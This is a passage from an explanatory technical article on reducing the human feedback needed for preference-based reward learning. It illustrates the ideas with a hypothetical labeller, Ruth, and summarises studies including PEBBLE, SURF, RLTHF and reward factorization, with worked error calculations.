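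Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger, since the first answers are the most informative and help most in choosing later questions. This schedule suits a fixed set of options. If the policy is still improving, the developer also has to save some of the labelling budget for the policy's latest attempts, because a large final batch would collect feedback only on the version that existed when the batch began.

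## Can reused and predicted answers replace new ones?

A learner can use each of Ruth's answers many times and predict answers she hasn't given. Neither adds information about what she wants, because whatever the learner calculates from her answers was already in them. If it does well with fewer answers, the missing information has come from somewhere else, such as an assumption about which attempts are alike, other people's judgements, earlier tasks or another AI system. Ruth then has to give fewer answers where the other source agrees with her, but the learner is misled where it doesn't.

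### One answer, many scores

Suppose a reward model is a weighted sum of brevity and formality, and both weights start at zero. Ruth prefers summary A to summary B. A is two points briefer and one point more formal. A training step changes the weights by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,z$$

where $z$ lists the differences in features, $p$ is the probability the model gave to her choice and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $p = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the weights become 0.2 for brevity and 0.1 for formality.

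These weights also apply to summaries Ruth has never read. If C is three points briefer than D and equally formal, the predicted chance that she prefers C rises from 50% to 65%. If E is four points more formal than F and equally long, the predicted chance that she prefers E rises from 50% to 60%.

But suppose Ruth chose A only because it was shorter. Her answer then made the first prediction better and the second worse. Another comparison, between a brief, casual summary and a long, formal one, would help correct the error. Until then, the error affects every score the model gives.

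During a training run in the Reddit study, the reward model scored about 15 summaries for every comparison it had learned from. A longer run wouldn't have averaged out the reward model's errors, because it repeats them in every episode.

### Errors grow as the policy moves

Suppose the learner has estimated the weight of formality with a standard error of 0.1, using pairs that differed by one or two points. For such pairs, the predicted gap in reward is typically off by 0.1 or 0.2. If the policy later writes summaries ten points more formal than the ones Ruth judged, the typical error grows to 1, even assuming that her liking for formality is linear. If she likes a little formality but dislikes too much of it, the predicted reward keeps rising while the summaries get worse.

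Training also selects for the model's mistakes, because it favours whatever scores highest. Suppose the policy can choose among equally good summaries whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest score among 10 of them will be about 0.8 too high, and the highest among 1,000 will be about 1.6 too high.

Both effects are consistent with the decline in quality that Stiennon and colleagues saw when their policy moved far from its starting point. Their penalty on such moves limits the decline, but correcting the reward model requires new answers about the policy's latest attempts.

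### Rescoring old practice

Each new batch of answers changes the reward model, so the scores it gave to earlier attempts go out of date. Christiano and colleagues trained only on fresh attempts, which takes a lot of practice. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, keep the old attempts and rescore them:

1. Before anyone answers a question, the robot practises alone. It earns a reward for reaching situations far from those it has already recorded.
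2. A teacher compares pairs of clips, and the learner fits a reward model to the answers.
3. The learner rescores every recorded attempt with the new model, including those from step 1, and trains the policy on them.
4. The policy makes new attempts, and the process returns to step 2.

The practice in step 1 makes the first questions more useful, because an untrained robot moves at random and a teacher can say little about two clips of random movement. Rescoring mainly reduces the amount of practice the robot needs. It also reduces the number of answers needed, but indirectly, because the teacher sees better attempts sooner when the policy learns faster.

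In most tests, the teacher was a script that compared clips by their true reward. On simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed at most 1,400 answers to match a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers' version of the earlier method, given up to 2,100 answers, did not match a policy trained on the true reward with its own algorithm. Because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, these numbers don't show exactly how much less feedback PEBBLE needs. In a separate test on a simulated four-legged robot, rescoring helped a lot by itself, and letting the robot practise alone first helped further.

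Lee and colleagues also acted as teachers themselves, and taught a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900. But a backflip has no official score for judging the two results against each other, and Lee and colleagues had built the system they were teaching.

### Predictions as labels

PEBBLE reuses the machine's attempts. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, add two ways to stretch the answers.

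The first method is to treat the reward model's confident predictions as if a teacher had given them. If the model gives one clip in an unjudged pair at least a 99% chance of winning (99.9% in some tasks), the learner records that clip as the winner and trains on that answer.

The second method is to crop the clips. Suppose a teacher has compared two clips of 50 steps. A stretch of 45 steps can start in six places in each clip, so one answer yields 36 slightly different pairs. This assumes the teacher would give the same answer for all of them, an assumption that is wrong if the robot fell over in the part the learner cut off.

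The two techniques also work together. If the model gives an answer a probability $p$ of 99%, training on that answer barely changes the model, because the correction is proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.01. If the learner instead takes the label from the full clips and trains on cropped ones, for which the model predicts the same answer with a probability of only 80%, the correction is 20 times as large.

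In a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF used 400 scripted answers to match training on the true reward. PEBBLE needed 2,500 in its original tests, about six times as many. On a walking task, the benefit was greatest with 50 or 100 answers.

Lowering the confidence threshold to 95% made the results worse. Even a well-calibrated model can be wrong about one in 20 of the pairs just above that threshold, compared with one in 100 at 99%. A model that has learned a false pattern can be wrong much more often. If all the brief summaries Ruth has judged were also formal, the model may confidently label thousands of pairs in favour of formality, and none of those labels can reveal the error. The script in these tests never made mistakes, so the results don't show how much damage a person's mistakes would do once the learner copied them into its predictions.

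### Judgements from other people

The internet already contains millions of judgements that resemble comparisons. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, collected such judgements from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. They trained language models to tell the better text from the worse, then fine-tuned the models on much smaller sets of comparisons, including the human comparisons of Reddit summaries and tests of common sense and ethics.

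With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra training clearly raised accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still raised the large models' accuracy, but by less. Askell and colleagues report the gains in accuracy but not how many answers the method saved.

They also found that a model can learn too much detail from the public data. When it learned to rank texts by popularity, it later had to unlearn some of that ranking. So they replaced each judgement that text A beats text B with two simpler ones, that A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad" and that B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good". After this change, accuracy was about 5 points higher with 500 pairs and 2 points higher with 5,000. Other people's judgements probably help Ruth's learner most with qualities that nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether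 a text makes sense.

### Earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open drawers and windows should need fewer answers to learn to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, prepare a reward model on ten earlier tasks. Fitting one model to all the tasks at once would work badly, because opening and closing a window need nearly opposite rewards. They look instead for starting weights $\psi$ from which a single training step on any one task gives a good reward model for it:

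$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$$

Here $D_i$ contains the comparisons from task $i$, $L$ is the usual loss on comparisons and $\alpha$ is the step size. When a teacher supplies answers about a new task, the learner restarts from $\psi$ and adapts using all the answers so far. Results were worse when it continued from its latest weights.

On six new robot-arm tasks, the method generally did as well as PEBBLE with a twentieth of the answers. Hejna and Sadigh say PEBBLE needs 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, which would take a person about 28 hours at four seconds each. A twentieth of that would take less than an hour and a half. In these tests, a script gave the answers. The saving also doesn't count the comparisons from the ten earlier tasks, which the researchers generated from the true rewards. A developer without such rewards would need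 another source of comparisons.

In smaller tests, real people gave the answers. When an ensemble of reward models disagreed most about a question, its two clips often looked identical to a person, so the researchers let people skip questions and mixed in more random ones. With the same number of human answers, the new method learned to close a window, while PEBBLE failed completely.

The earlier tasks helped less with closing a door. They had taught the reward model to favour grasping objects, but a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. PEBBLE made some progress on this task without any earlier training. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

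### Labels from a language model

An AI system can also answer in a person's place. Developers give a language model the task, the criteria for a good reply and the two replies, and ask it for a short reason and a choice. Most tests of active selection with language models already use labels from programs.

Whether more AI labels help depends largely on whether the labeller's mistakes are random. If it disagrees with Ruth on a random quarter of pairs, a learner can average out the mistakes over many labels. But if it always picks the longer summary and she likes short ones, more labels only reinforce the learner's mistaken preference for long summaries.

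Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, divide the work so that people answer only where the AI labels look doubtful:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labels every pair.
2. The learner fits a reward model to these labels and computes, for each pair, how much higher it scores GPT-4o's choice than the other reply.
3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so the learner keeps it. A large negative gap means that it strongly contradicts the pattern, so the learner reverses it without asking anyone.
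4. People label some of the pairs with weaker negative gaps or gaps near zero.
5. The learner fits a new reward model to the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels it trusts most. It then repeats the process from step 2.

The researchers tested this on 161,000 pairs of chat replies and 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Human labels for 6% of the chat pairs (about 9,700) raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and labels for 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The table shows how often policies trained on different labels beat the starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

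| Source of labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For summaries, GPT-4o's labels were already almost as good as the human ones, so there was little left to gain.

Human answers helped much more when the learner also repeated them and dropped doubtful AI labels. In a test with a weaker AI labeller, accuracy on the chat data was about 75% after five rounds without human answers. Five rounds with human answers but neither of those steps gave almost the same result, because a few thousand correct answers have little effect when mixed with a much larger number of wrong ones. With human answers and both steps, accuracy reached 87.7%.

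The saving would probably be smaller with real labellers. The study took its "human" labels from public datasets instead of collecting new ones. Xu and colleagues considered many of these labels wrong, so they fitted a reward model to all of them and reversed the 25% of chat labels and 20% of summary labels that contradicted its predictions. This made the resulting labels unusually easy for a reward model to predict. It also required a complete set of human labels, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. With the original labels, the policy trained on human answers alone won 51.0% of the time on chat instead of 55.7%.

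The method can also miss consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o always favours longer replies, the reward model learns to do so too, and the wrong labels end up among those with large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from that group, but the sample contains less than 0.1% of the data.

### A few numbers for each person

So far, Ruth has been the only person whose preferences matter. A company with a million users can't ask each of them for thousands of comparisons, but it may not need to if their tastes vary in only a few ways. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward function of person $i$ as

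$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\, \phi_j(x, y)$$

The functions $\phi_j$ are the same for everyone, and the learner finds them from many people's comparisons of the same replies. Some measure recognisable qualities, such as formality. For a new person, the learner only has to find the $J$ weights $\lambda_{ij}$. In one dataset, using more than six functions brought little improvement.

Fifteen comparisons carry at most 15 bits, or 2.5 bits for each of six weights. That is enough to place each weight in one of five or six ranges. The same 15 bits would be almost useless for a reward model with 4,096 separate weights.

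Shenfeld and colleagues first tested the method with a language model that played 84 users, each with two of 14 traits, such as liking short replies. Picking one user out of 84 takes only 6.4 bits of information, so the simulation suited the method well. The method needed one twenty-fifth as many answers as fitting a separate reward model to each user. Active selection accounted for part of the reduction, since 15 selected questions did as well as more than 40 random ones.

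They then asked 28 volunteers to make 30 comparisons each, and used the first 15 to learn each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's usual reply and a version adapted to them, without knowing which was which. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). They never compared their own version with one adapted to somebody else, so some of the advantage may come from changes that most people would like.

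The shared functions in this study came entirely from simulated users, so they can't represent a taste that none of those users had. If Ruth wants summaries to leave out people's names and no function measures this, the learner won't learn it no matter how many questions she answers.

The first users also have to give more answers than later ones. The simulated dataset contained 8,400 comparisons. If a separate reward model takes 375 answers per person and the shared functions reduce this to 15, each new user saves 360 answers. A developer who collected such a dataset from people would therefore need 24 new users before the answers saved exceeded the answers collected.

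### How many answers is a borrowed estimate worth?

Suppose a learner borrows its first estimate of how much Ruth values brevity from other people, an AI labeller or an earlier task. Estimating this from $n$ of her own nearly even comparisons between summaries that differ by one point would give a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. A borrowed estimate that is off by $\delta$ is therefore about as accurate as one based on $4/\delta^2$ of her answers.

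| Error in the borrowed estimate | Comparisons by Ruth that would do as well |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |

The borrowed estimate does harm if the learner gives it too much weight. Suppose it is off by 0.5 and the learner weights it as heavily as 1,000 answers. After 100 real answers from Ruth, the combined estimate is still off by about 0.45, while her answers alone would have given an error of about 0.2. A demonstration also gives the learner a starting estimate before the first comparison, but that estimate comes from Ruth herself.

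The learner can't estimate $\delta$ without asking her. A developer can set aside 100 of her answers, chosen at random, and measure how often the borrowed source predicts them correctly. The standard error of that rate is at most 5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a source that matches her answers 90% of the time from one that matches them 75% of the time. The sample has to include pairs on which the source's predictions are confident, because checking only uncertain pairs would miss its consistent mistakes.
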